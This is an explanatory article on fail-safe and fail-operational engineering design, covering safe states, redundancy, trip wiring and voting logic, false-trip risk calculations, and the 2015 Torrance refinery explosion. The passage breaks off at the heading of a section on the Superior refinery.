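# When stopping is not the safe state: fail-safe and fail-operational design

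## What a safe state is, and the ways a system can be built to fail

Fail-safe and fail-operational design are two ways of deciding in advance what a machine will do when part of it breaks. A fail-safe machine moves to a condition in which it can do little harm, usually by stopping. A fail-operational machine keeps working despite the fault. *Fail-safe Systems*, an IEEE overview, traces the fail-safe idea to railway signalling in the late nineteenth century, when a broken wire or failed relay would make a signal show "stop" rather than a false "proceed". Engineers now apply the same logic to reactor shutdown circuits, factory machinery and car brakes.

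A circular saw suits the fail-safe approach well. Once the power is off and the blade has stopped, the danger is gone, and the saw can stay like that for a year without becoming less safe. Shutting down an airliner at cruising height doesn't make it safe, because the people aboard still need it to fly. It will not be safe in the way the stopped saw is until it has landed, which takes anything from minutes to hours of controlled flight.

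### What makes a state safe

A safe state is a condition in which the risk stays acceptably low for as long as the system must remain there. Published definitions are similar. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in refineries and chemical plants (IEC, 2003) defines the safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", where safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. For road vehicles, *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. Neither definition mentions stopping. The paper also cites the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz for the point that the safe state belongs to the thing under control, not to the computer that controls it, so a flight computer that halts cleanly does not make the aircraft safe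 by doing so.

Which state is safe depends on the hazard. Factory engineers normally make a machine safe by removing its energy, but ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association, rules this out wherever losing energy would create a hazard. Its example is a powered clamp that releases a tool when the power fails. Engineers can make that machine's motor safe by cutting its power, but they must keep the clamp powered.

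Whether a response is safe also depends on the operating conditions at the time, which can change while every part of the machine still works. ZVEI describes a driverless factory vehicle that stops when its scanner detects a person ahead. If a burst pipe wets the floor, the brakes and scanner work as well as before, but the stopping distance grows and may exceed the scanner's detection range. Stopping when the scanner detects someone, which was safe on a dry floor, may then no longer be safe.

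Some safe states last only for a limited time. A run-flat tyre lets a driver go on after a puncture, but only up to a certain speed and only as far as a workshop. IEC adds in a note that some safe states exist only while someone or something keeps controlling the process, whether for a short period or indefinitely. Level flight is an example, and a loose definition of "hazard" handles it badly. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary chapter on system safety, considers calling any state a hazard if some plausible condition of the surroundings would turn it into an accident, and observes that routine airline flight would then qualify, because an aircraft could fly into a storm.

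Finally, other equipment may rely on the function that has stopped, or may have to handle the effects of stopping it. IEC requires plant designers to list states that are safe individually but hazardous together. For example, several process units may each protect themselves by releasing gas to the same flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. One release is routine, but all of them at once can overload the flare. GE's *Concurrent Safe State Hazards*, a software manual for plant engineers, has a separate record for such combinations, which suggests they occur often enough to need one.

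A system can have more than one safe state. IEC notes that a plant may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one, and a crew with a failing engine may be able to continue, divert or land at once. Each of these needs its own safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument must also cover the transition to the safe state, even for the saw, because its blade still cuts while it slows to a stop.

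Stolte and colleagues give a fuller example of an automated car with two ways of stopping. The ordinary driving software plans a safe stop if it still can. Otherwise, a separate function called Safe Halt follows an emergency path that the driving software prepared earlier, using its own obstacle detection to monitor that path. The two methods depend on different equipment, so evidence for one provides little support for the other. The stopping place, which the standards call the car's "minimal risk condition", also needs a proof. They assume that proof and say that supplying it requires further research.

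The argument for a safe state should cover how quickly the system reaches it and whether the system stays there. For a safety function that must work continuously and has no spare, IEC requires the system to detect a fault and act on it in less time than the hazard takes to develop. Once a safety system has brought the process to a safe state, IEC expects it to hold that state until someone resets it, unless the specification provides otherwise.

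### Five ways to fail

A *failure* is the event of a part ceasing to do what it should, and a *fault* is the state of being broken or abnormal. In the machinery standards, which ZVEI follows, the failure comes first and leaves a fault behind, whereas in the car industry's standard, which Stolte and colleagues use, the fault comes first and causes the failure. Both orders make sense, depending on which level of the system is being described. A worn bearing is a fault in a pump. It makes the pump seize, which is a failure of the pump, and the seized pump is then a fault in the cooling system, which may fail in turn.

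Designers can partly decide what a system does after a fault. A *fail-safe* system moves to a safe state, usually by stopping. On many gas cookers, a small sensor in the flame holds the gas valve open, so the valve springs shut if the flame goes out or the sensor breaks.

In a *fail-passive* design, the faulty part shuts down without disturbing the rest of the system and leaves its job to a person or another part. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car skidding, can work this way. When it fails, it shuts down and a warning lamp comes on, but the driver still has ordinary brakes and steering. In aviation, the term describes certain automatic landing systems.

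*Fail-soft* design, or graceful degradation, reduces performance in planned steps without ending the function. For example, a car engine's limp-home mode lets the driver finish the trip slowly. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault, as a laptop does when the mains supply fails and the battery takes over. A *fail-secure* system keeps access closed when it fails, like a storeroom lock that stays locked in a power cut.

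Fail-safe and fail-secure designs can conflict, and the standard example is a door with an electric lock. According to *Fail safe vs. fail secure* in The Construction Specifier, a fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, while a fail-secure lock needs power to unlock. If the power fails during a fire, the fail-safe lock lets anyone through, including thieves. The fail-secure lock keeps thieves out but may trap people inside.

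On most doors, designers avoid choosing between security and escape by fitting a mechanical handle on the inside that opens the door whatever the lock is doing on the outside. A handle alone is not enough when an electromagnet holds the door shut, so American model codes typically require the lock to release on a fire alarm or a loss of power. *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), from the door hardware website iDigHardware, stresses that the aim is to let people out freely, not to let them in.

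Stairwell doors in tall buildings must unlock from the stair side during a fire, because people on the stairs may need to get back onto a floor. They must also stay latched, because they are fire barriers. Some doors use an electric strike, a powered plate in the frame that grips or frees the latch. A fail-safe strike releases the latch when it loses power, iDigHardware explains, so the door no longer holds against fire. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, accordingly calls for fail-secure strikes on fire-rated doors. But a fail-secure strike blocks re-entry from the stairs. A fail-safe lock in the door itself meets both requirements because it unlocks the door without unlatching it. Losing power frees the lever, and the latch stays in the frame until somebody turns the lever.

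A locked ward or a prison wing needs another arrangement, because its doors should stay locked to the occupants during a power cut. National Research Council Canada says one building-code rule for such doors is meant to ensure that staff can still release them when the power or the lock fails.

The same conflict appears in definitions of "fail-safe". Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, lists two meanings. One is a synonym for fail-secure. The other is a way of ending a system's functions that protects data, property and life, though it may still compromise security. Shirey calls the two "opposing design alternatives" and tells people writing internet standards not to use the word without defining it. The *fail safe* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives only the protective meaning, which is how the term is always used here.

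### The Stolte taxonomy

Automotive research has the same problem as security. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the literature and found 22 publications on automated driving that use terms such as fail-operational without defining them. The definitions that do exist differ. In six works, a fail-operational system keeps a core function running just long enough to reach a defined state, while in four others it keeps its full function and carries on as normal. A car maker that orders "fail-operational" steering could therefore get a system that, after a failure, steers all the way to the destination or only long enough to pull over.

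Other fields give these terms additional meanings. Kopetz counts a system as fail-operational even if it provides only a minimal level of service after a failure. One pair of safety scholars reserves "fail-safe" for a system designed not to fail, and calls the usual idea "safe fail". In a widely used scheme for computing, Avizienis and co-authors apply "fail-passive" to a system whose output sticks at one value, which is quite different from dropping out.

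Stolte and colleagues derive five terms from four criteria, taken in a fixed order: whether a fault is present, whether the system can maintain a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and whether its available performance reaches the nominal level, meaning the level expected of a fault-free system.

| Term | Fault present | Safe state | Specified function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
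| Operational | no | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | yes | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | yes | yes | yes | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | yes | yes | no | not applicable |
| Fail-unsafe | yes | no | not decisive | not applicable |

They also define this formally. Let *f* be a combination of simultaneous faults. The system's operability *o*(*f*) is 1 if it is in a safe state and providing its function, 0 if it is in a safe state without the function, and −1 otherwise. Performance then separates the two cases in which *o*(*f*) = 1. Because operability depends on *f*, a system is fail-operational only for particular combinations of faults, and one overlooked combination is enough to make the label false for the system as a whole.

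Their term "fail-degraded" means the same as fail-soft in this vocabulary. The table omits fail-secure because the car standard defines harm as injury to people, not loss of property, so a theft would not count. The table also omits fail-passive, but a part that shuts off without disturbing the rest of the system counts as fail-safe at its own level, as their worked example shows.

In a car with steer-by-wire, for example, electronics rather than a steering column turn the wheels. Two motors, A and B, push on the same steering rack, and a control unit divides the work between them. If motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism forces it to produce no torque. Motor A is fail-safe because it stops working and stays in a defined, harmless condition.

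The class of the whole steering system depends on motor B. Suppose the specification calls for 10 units of torque. If B can supply 10 alone, the steering is fail-operational for this fault. If B can supply only 6, and 6 is enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B can supply only 2, which is too little to steer safely, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A is itself fail-safe and worked as designed.

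The exercise also shows that the taxonomy relies on prior assumptions, since the rest of the example follows only if the control unit is assumed to be fail-operational. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the taxonomy in the series development of a real product, and they doubt whether engineers can divide the faults of a complex system into a neat list of combinations. The taxonomy is mainly useful for making people ask "for which faults, and at which level?"

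### Spare parts and shared causes

The second steering motor is an example of redundancy, which means having more than one way to do the same job. The spare may be identical to the original or diverse, meaning built differently. Redundancy does not by itself make a system fail-safe because, as IEEE points out, backup components do not guarantee that a failure has a safe outcome.

How much a spare helps depends on how independent its failures are from those of the part it backs up. Suppose each of two motors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during some period. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each motor's failures come from something that disables the other as well, such as a shared power supply. The chance of losing both is then at least 5 per cent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000,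 which is about fifty times higher. A third motor on the same supply would hardly help.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several redundant parts together. IEC asks designers to consider, for example, whether the same dirt could plug both a plant's relief valves and the sensors of its safety system, and how diverse and physically separate the protective layers are. Parts wear out at random but at fairly predictable rates, whereas IEC says that failures built in by a mistake in specification, hardware or software are hard to predict statistically. Two identical computers running the same faulty program can produce the same error at the same time.

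A spare can also fail without anyone knowing. ZVEI notes that in the common two-channel designs for factory machines, a fault in one channel may go undetected until the next time the machine needs the safety function. Until then, the machine has only one working channel.

### The case for stopping and the case for continuing

When a system is safe without power, stopping is usually the best response to a fault. ZVEI calls cutting the power the most elementary reaction to a fault, and a major advantage is that a power failure has the same result. The designer only has to prove that the machine detects the fault, that the energy is removed, and that nothing restarts by itself, without needing to know exactly what broke.

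Stopping one machine can halt a whole production line, and ZVEI reports that unwanted stops tempt people to tamper with the safety equipment. A bypassed protective device no longer protects anyone, so a machine designed to stop too readily can be less safe in practice than on paper.

A machine needs much more to keep running after a fault than to stop. For two-channel machines, ZVEI wants diagnostics detailed enough to tell a tolerable fault from an intolerable one. It also wants a "decision-maker", the logic that chooses between continuing and stopping, built to at least the same safety level as the function it supervises. The machine must signal to operators that it is running in a degraded condition. For time-limited operation, the designer must also show that the machine resists common-cause failure, and the machine must stop after any fault that comes from a shared cause or a design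 error. After a tolerable fault, the machine may run on one channel for a limited time, up to a week with current equipment, and must be repaired before it starts a second such period.

ZVEI does not let designers extend that limit based only on the calculation for random failures, because that calculation leaves out a later failure from a shared cause. This caution is more persuasive because most of the paper's contributors work for firms that sell safety controls and have an interest in keeping machines running.

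ZVEI said in 2019 that no standard yet described the idea, but IEC had allowed something similar for process plants in 2003. If a part fails in a subsystem that can tolerate one fault, operators may keep the process running while they repair it, within the repair time that the safety calculation assumed. If the subsystem has no spare and acts only when called upon, they may also keep the process running during the repair, provided that other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the working system did. If it has no spare and must act continuously, the fault must lead to an action that achieves or maintains a safe state, and IEC does not offer the alternative of repair while the process runs. A switch performs that action on the saw, but an airliner in flight needs another means of flying, already on board and independent of the one that failed.

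## A pressure trip on a process vessel: how to wire a shutdown and how often it should fire

Cutting off a refinery vessel's feed usually makes the vessel safe, so it is more like the saw than the airliner. But the plant then has to start up again, which has its own dangers. Engineers designing an automatic shutdown have to decide what happens when the shutdown equipment fails and how many sensors must agree before it acts.

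Goteti (2020), in *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, gives the example of a vessel that normally runs at 3 bar and is rated for up to 5. A controller keeps the pressure steady by adjusting a valve. If the pressure still climbs, an alarm sounds at 3.5 bar, an automatic trip closes a shutdown valve at 3.75, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 4. Goteti assumes the controller fails once in ten years, and the trip and relief valve each fail one time in 100 when needed. The vessel would then rupture 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 100,000 years, which is the example's target.

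### De-energize-to-trip

The trip consists of a pressure transmitter, a logic solver and the shutdown valve on the feed line. The transmitter sends its reading down a cable as a current, normally between 4 and 20 milliamps. The logic solver, usually a computer reserved for safety functions, compares the reading with the 3.75 bar limit. While the pressure is below the limit, the logic solver powers a small solenoid valve, which lets compressed air hold the shutdown valve open against a spring. To trip, the logic solver switches that power off. The solenoid valve then vents the air, and the spring closes the shutdown valve.

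Engineers call this arrangement de-energize-to-trip. A cut wire to the solenoid, a failed power supply or a loss of air pressure has the same effect as a command to trip. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, gives the spring-closed valve as an example of fail-safe design but notes that the same faults will stop the plant when nothing is wrong with the process.

The sensor end needs more care because a transmitter that loses power sends no current, and on a high-pressure trip a low current looks like a low pressure. The logic solver has to treat a current below the normal range as a fault, not a reading. In *Energise to trip?*, Foord and Howard mention another solution, a reverse-acting transmitter whose signal falls as the pressure rises. If it loses power, the plant trips without any extra diagnostics, but they warn that it is more complicated to manage and maintain.

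De-energizing to trip does not protect against faults that leave the power on. The narrow tube between the vessel and the transmitter can clog, so the transmitter never registers the rising pressure. The shutdown valve can stick open, or leak when closed. Engineers call such faults dangerous undetected failures if the equipment's own diagnostics miss them. They stay hidden until someone tests the equipment or the pressure rises high enough to require a shutdown.

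### Energize-to-trip

An energize-to-trip system needs power to act, so it stops protecting if the power or the wiring fails. It suits cases where acting by mistake is itself dangerous. IDC's *Energize to Trip* (2009), an engineering newsletter with a tutorial by the safety specialist Dave Macdonald, gives the example of fire and gas protection on offshore platforms and in public buildings. If those systems were de-energize-to-trip, a broken wire would set off a sudden deluge of water, which Macdonald considers just as hazardous as a fire. The same reasoning applies to systems that flood a room with extinguishing gas, since carbon dioxide can suffocate anyone still inside. Macdonald also includes emergency stop buttons at aircraft refuelling points, which have so many cables that breaks would cause false stops too often.

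In other cases the safety action itself needs energy. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* lists opening a motor-driven valve to relieve pressure, starting a pump, and injecting a chemical that slows a reaction. The hazard analysis identifies which action will make the process safe, and that action often determines the wiring. A mistake at this stage can be serious, as at Fukushima Daiichi, where valves that closed on loss of power cut off a cooling system the reactor needed.

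In data that Foord and Howard cite, about 90 per cent of relay failures leave the circuit open. An open circuit trips a de-energize-to-trip system, but it prevents an energize-to-trip system from tripping when needed.

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, therefore sets extra conditions for equipment that does not go to its safe state when it loses power. The equipment must have a backup supply, such as a battery, and a way to detect both a broken circuit and a loss of power. One way to detect a broken circuit is to run a constant pilot current through it that is too weak to operate the device at the far end. If the current stops, the wire has broken and an alarm can sound. Macdonald describes a version that uses low-power pulses and notes that batteries last much longer in these systems because the circuits draw little power until they act.

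Even so, the power supply is now part of the safety function, so Risknowlogy says engineers must include it in the reliability calculation. They must also check for hidden faults, which is called proof testing, more often than on a de-energize-to-trip system. Foord and Howard conclude that energize-to-trip can work but is easier to get wrong, and that some systems described as de-energize-to-trip contain energize-to-trip elements.

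### How many channels must agree

With one transmitter, a single hidden fault can disable the trip, and a single false reading can stop the plant. Designers can add channels and use a voting rule to decide when to trip. A 1oo2 (one out of two) design trips the plant when either channel signals a trip, a 2oo2 design when both do, and a 2oo3 design when any two of the three do.

Real systems vote separately at each stage. Two shutdown valves in series on one pipe are always 1oo2, as Lundteigen notes, because either can stop the flow. The arithmetic is simpler if each channel is a complete chain from transmitter to valve. Let *L* be the rate of dangerous undetected failures in one channel and *T* the time between proof tests. Let *S* be the rate of safe failures, which make a channel signal a trip when none is needed, and *R* the time needed to repair one.

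| Design | Average probability of failure on demand | Spurious trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | *LT*/2 | *S* |
| 1oo2 | (*LT*)²/3 | 2*S* |
| 2oo2 | *LT* | 2*S*²*R* |
| 2oo3 | (*LT*)² | 6*S*²*R* |

The middle column gives the chance that the function is in a hidden failed state when a demand arrives. Lundteigen, in *Reliability Analysis*, derives it by averaging over the time between tests. The probability that one channel has failed by time *t* after a test is about *Lt*, which rises from zero to *LT* and averages *LT*/2. A 1oo2 design fails only if both channels have failed, which has probability (*Lt*)² and averages (*LT*)²/3. A 2oo2 design fails if either channel has failed, which doubles the single-channel figure to *LT*. A 2oo3 design fails if any of its three pairs of channels has failed, which triples the 1oo2 figure to (*LT*)². These approximations hold when *LT* is well below 0.1.

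The right-hand column follows similar reasoning. A 1oo2 design trips falsely if either channel does, at a rate of 2*S*. In a 2oo3 design, one of the three channels must fail first, at a rate of 3*S*, and one of the other two must fail before technicians repair the first, with a probability of 2*SR*. Multiplying the two gives a false trip rate of 6*S*²*R*.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives a rule for false trips. If a safety function needs *M* of *N* channels to act, at least *N* − *M* + 1 channels must stay untripped to avoid a false trip. A 1oo2 design can lose one channel and still protect the vessel, but both channels must stay untripped to keep the plant running. A 2oo3 design can tolerate one failure of either kind, whether a channel fails to trip or trips falsely. The rule is easy to misapply. Ye found a wrong formula for 2oo4 in a 2002 technical report from the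 automation society ISA, and the oil company Saudi Aramco took its own formulas from that report.

### Why shared causes dominate

The formulas in the table leave out common-cause failures. Let *b* be the fraction of each channel's failures that have a common cause. The failure probability of a 1oo2 design then becomes ((1 − *b*)*LT*)²/3 + *bLT*/2, and that of a 2oo3 design becomes ((1 − *b*)*LT*)² + *bLT*/2. The added term is the single-channel formula multiplied by *b*, because a cause that disables every channel makes the group fail like one device.

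Shared failures usually account for most of the failure probability, as with the two steering motors, because only the independent term is squared. If *LT* is 0.01 and *b* is 5 per cent, the independent part of the 1oo2 figure is 0.00003 and the shared part is 0.00025. Lundteigen compares designs with similar failure rates and annual tests, in which any one channel can trip the plant. Going from two channels to four reduces the failure probability more than 20,000-fold if all failures are independent, but by only about 10 per cent if 5 per cent of them have a shared cause.

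Typical values of *b* for dangerous undetected failures range from 1 to 10 per cent. A Norwegian data handbook that Lundteigen quotes suggested 10 per cent for two pilot valves on the same shutdown valve and 5 per cent for pilot valves on different ones. Separate cable routes and different sensing principles lower *b*. In Lundteigen's example of a complete trip with three voting sensors, one logic solver and two valves, including shared causes raises the calculated failure probability from about 0.0007 to 0.0022. Shared failures of the two valves account for more than half of the 0.0022.

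The same correction applies to false trips. For a 2oo3 design, the rate becomes 6((1 − *b*)*S*)²*R* + *bS*. With *S* at 0.02 a year, *b* at 5 per cent and eight-hour repairs, the shared term, *bS*, is about 500 times larger than the independent term. Ye notes that engineers can often drop the independent term.

### What a false trip can do

False trips can do harm, even though IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, classes the failures that cause them as safe because they put the process into what should be a safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while the system is being restored. The explosions at the Torrance and Superior refineries, for example, happened during standby and shutdown. Ye adds that frequent false trips make operators distrust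 the system and, as on factory machines, tempt them to bypass it.

Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish three events. In a spurious operation, one element acts without a demand; in a spurious trip, enough elements do so to carry out the safety function; and in a spurious shutdown, some or all of the process stops. One faulty transmitter in a 2oo3 group causes a spurious operation but no trip. A spurious trip can also be dangerous before anyone tries to restart. Their lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a valve that closes by mistake on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that splits oil, gas and water. The fluid still flowing in then has nowhere to go.

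Voting does not prevent every false trip. The slides also describe fire detectors that react to reflected sunlight, or to a real but harmless flame from welding. Lundteigen and Rausand add the rate of these false demands to the total under any voting arrangement, because a welding flame can set off two detectors as easily as one. The values of *S* in the table exclude these events.

### Adding up both kinds of accident

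A design that rarely misses a demand may trip falsely quite often, so comparing designs on safety alone means counting accidents from both causes:

Total accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand + spurious trip rate × probability of an accident per trip.

In this example, *L* is 0.01 a year, *T* is one year, *S* is 0.02 a year and *b* is 5 per cent. Repairs take eight hours, and demands come 0.1 times a year, as in Goteti's example. Every missed demand causes an accident, as does one in every 1,000 false trips, counting the restart that follows. These figures are illustrative, and the share of false trips that cause accidents is the hardest to estimate.

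| Design | Probability of failure on demand | False trips per year | Accidents from missed demands, per 100,000 years | Accidents from false trips, per 100,000 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.0050 | 0.020 | 50 | 2.0 | 52 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00028 | 0.039 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 2oo2 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00034 | 0.0010 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The 2oo3 design is about 20 per cent more likely than 1oo2 to miss a demand, but its total accident rate is about half as high. It trips falsely once in 1,000 years, compared with once in 26 years for 1oo2. The 2oo2 design has the same false trip rate as 2oo3 but misses far too many demands. (The 1oo2 trip rate is (2 − *b*)*S*, the formula in Lundteigen and Rausand's slides, because a shared cause that affects both channels produces one trip, not two. With the simpler 2*S*, the 1oo2 total is 6.8.)

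### When the ranking reverses

The 2oo3 design is safer only if false trips are dangerous enough and demands are rare enough. With the other figures unchanged, 1oo2 becomes safer if demands come more than about 0.63 times a year (once every 19 months), or if fewer than about one in 6,300 false trips leads to an accident. It also becomes safer if tests are more than about two and a half years apart, because hidden faults then have longer to build up in two channels of the 2oo3 design.

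These thresholds assume that a shared cause always disables every channel. In practice it may disable only two out of three, which still defeats a 2oo3 design because it needs two working channels. The PDS method, a Norwegian approach that Lundteigen describes, therefore doubles the shared term for 2oo3 and leaves it unchanged for 1oo2. With this change, the totals are about 6.2 accidents per 100,000 years for 2oo3 and 6.8 for 1oo2. The ranking now reverses at about 0.12 demands a year, just above the 0.1 in the example, so a modest error in the demand rate could remove the advantage of 2oo3.

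The relief valve makes false trips account for a larger share of accidents. If it deals with 99 out of 100 missed demands, as Goteti assumes, accidents from missed demands fall by a factor of 100. Accidents from false trips stay the same, unless the relief valve would prevent some of them too. In the simple model, the total falls to 2.5 accidents per 100,000 years for a single channel, 3.9 for 1oo2 and about 0.13 for 2oo3. Adding a second channel that can trip the plant on its own can therefore make a well-protected vessel less safe.

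More frequent tests find hidden faults sooner, but Lundteigen notes that fully closing a shutdown valve to test it may mean stopping the process. If a planned stop were as risky as a false trip, one a year would add 100 accidents per 100,000 years, far more than the total for either redundant design. A planned stop is probably safer than a sudden one, but the possible added risk is still a good reason to test valves when the plant is already down. Between full tests, technicians can check whether a valve will start to close by moving it through about a fifth of its travel, which disturbs the process little or not at all. This partial test cannot show whether the valve will close completely.

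### What IEC 61511 requires

The standard limits missed demands through safety integrity levels (SILs), which are bands of reliability from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A risk analysis determines how much protection the function must provide. In IEC (2016), a SIL 2 function that acts on demand must have an average failure probability from 0.001 up to 0.01, and a SIL 3 function from 0.0001 up to 0.001. The specification must also define the safe state, the assumed demand rate and the response time, and include requirements for test intervals and common-cause failures.

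Ye reports that the standard requires the specification to give a maximum allowable rate of spurious (false) trips for each safety function. The standard provides no formula for calculating that rate, and Ye says safety engineers often ignore the requirement because they concentrate on the SIL. A later paper, *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* (Qi, Kan and colleagues, 2020), proposes such formulas for any voting arrangement and uses numerical calculations to look for the best arrangements.

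In the worked example, both 1oo2 and 2oo3 fall in the SIL 3 band, so the SIL is no basis for choosing between them. A limit on false trips can be one. If the specification allowed at most one in 50 years, for example, only 2oo3 would meet it. To set that limit on safety grounds, the plant's owner would need to estimate how often a trip and restart at that plant ends in an accident.

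## Torrance and Superior: two refinery explosions during standby and shutdown

The figures usually quoted on the danger of stopping and restarting a plant show the share of accidents that happen during transient operation, which means start-up, shutdown, standby or any other change between steady states. They do not give the chance that a single shutdown will end in an accident.

The most common claim is that refineries and petrochemical plants spend less than 10 per cent of their time in transient operation but have at least half of their process safety incidents then. *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article by two ExxonMobil engineers, makes this claim and cites an analysis of past incidents that I. M. Duguid published in 1998. In a digest on start-ups and shutdowns, CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, attributes the 50 per cent figure to a "2010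 study". That study is the same article, so the digest and the article count as one piece of evidence. CSB also says in the digest that incidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation, a figure that comes from 1992 loss data.

Insurance data give a lower share. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) cites a 2016 analysis of major losses in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries. Failures in operating the plant were the main cause of 57 per cent of the losses, and 63 per cent of those came during transient operation. Multiplying the two gives about 36 per cent of all the losses.

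The share looks lower still in an older count. CSB (2005) had investigated 38 significant incidents since 1998, and only three (8 per cent), which killed 22 people, happened during the start-up of continuous process equipment. But this count leaves out shutdowns, and AIChE (2005), the American chemical engineers' institute, adds that other serious incidents happened during batch start-ups or maintenance after a power cut.

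If half of all incidents happen during the tenth of the time spent in transient operation, an hour of transient operation produces about nine times as many incidents as an hour of steady running. If the share is the insurers' 36 per cent, the ratio is about five. The pressure-trip calculation uses the accident rate per false trip, which can't be worked out from either ratio without also knowing how many shutdowns there were and how long they lasted.

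### Keeping fuel and air apart

The explosions at Torrance and Superior both began in a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into petrol and other light products. The oil meets a hot powdered catalyst in a tall pipe called the riser, vaporises, and breaks into smaller molecules. The vapour passes through the reactor to the main column, a distillation tower that separates the products.

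The reaction coats the catalyst with coke, a carbon-rich solid. The coated catalyst drops through a slide valve into the regenerator, where a blower supplies air and the coke burns off at just over 700°C. The clean catalyst then flows through a second slide valve back to the riser.

While the unit runs, controlled pressures keep the catalyst moving and the fuel and air apart, according to CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022). When the catalyst stops, operators use steam as a barrier instead, feeding it into the reactor until the pressure there is higher than on either side. Any leak then carries steam outwards, keeping air out of the main column and fuel out of the regenerator. Closed slide valves reduce the leakage but cannot stop it, because they need small gaps to move freely when hot.

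### Torrance: standby with both barriers gone

The cracking unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had a standby state called Safe Park. On 16 February 2015, vibration in the expander, a turbine that runs on gas from the regenerator, reached its limit, and the control system put the unit into Safe Park. The system stopped the feed and the main air blower, closed both slide valves and sent steam into the riser. Oil kept circulating through the main column. The electrostatic precipitator, which uses charged plates to remove catalyst dust from the exhaust gas, also stayed on. It makes sparks in normal use.

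In this state, ExxonMobil relied on two barriers, steam pressure in the reactor and a plug of catalyst on top of each closed slide valve. CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes the order in which they failed. The catalyst plug below the reactor drained within minutes through a hole in the valve, where abrasive catalyst had worn away about 16 square inches (100 square centimetres) over six years.

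The steam barrier failed two days later, during a repair. The expander would not restart, so managers decided to look inside it. They reused a "variance", an approved departure from the refinery's rules for isolating equipment, from a similar repair in 2012. It required closed slide valves and at least 2,000 pounds of steam an hour, but no analysis supported that figure. One manager took the variance to five others for approval, one at a time. Nobody checked whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012.

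On the morning of 18 February, workers came to fit a blind, a solid metal plate, at the expander's outlet and found steam escaping from the open joint. The steam was coming from the reactor through the worn valve, which meant the catalyst plug was missing. A manager wrote in that morning's meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The work continued, and the shift supervisor had the steam flow to the riser cut from about 20,000 pounds an hour to about 7,500 so that the workers could reach the joint.

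That was well above the written minimum and slightly more than the flow in 2012. But in 2012 the catalyst plug had held, and the pressure in the main column was only about half as high. In 2015 a leaking heat exchanger was letting light hydrocarbon into the column and raising its pressure. With less steam, the reactor's pressure fell below the column's. Hydrocarbon flowed backwards through the reactor, the worn valve and the regenerator towards the precipitator.

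In Safe Park the regenerator was too cool to burn the hydrocarbon. The detectors ahead of the precipitator could not detect it because they measured carbon monoxide. ExxonMobil's staff had assumed that any hydrocarbon reaching that point would have partly burned, which would have produced carbon monoxide. At 8:07 a supervisor's personal gas alarm sounded, and by about 8:40 several more had gone off. Operators evacuated the area and raised the steam flow to 35,000 pounds an hour, but the hydrocarbon had already passed the valve, and the precipitator exploded at 8:48.

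Four contract workers were injured while running away and sought first aid. A large piece of debris landed within a few feet of tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

### Why Safe Park was not a proven safe state

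ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park, but none for staying in it. It had not set limits within which the state was safe, or a point at which operators had to shut the unit down completely. Operators also had only indirect evidence that the barriers existed. They inferred that there was a catalyst plug from the valve's closed position, and that the reactor's pressure was high enough from the steam flow. CSB suggests measuring the catalyst level and the pressure difference directly.

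Operators tested the slide valve only by partly closing it. As with a shutdown valve, this could not show whether the valve would seal. In its document on the valve, ExxonMobil assumed four to five years between overhauls. The company's hazard review covered erosion only during normal operation, and it listed a financial consequence but no safety consequence.

Staying in Safe Park allowed a quicker restart, and the company's staff believed that a full shutdown, being an unusual operation, could expose people to greater hazards. That concern was reasonable given the accident figures. But standby is also a transient operation, and nobody analysed the danger of staying in it with one of the two barriers missing. Clarke recommends that companies never penalise operators for shutting down a unit when the situation becomes too ambiguous for comfort.

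According to the CSB, the refinery's new owner has since written a Safe Park procedure, and the precipitator now switches off if the main air blower stops.

### Superior: air in the fuel side

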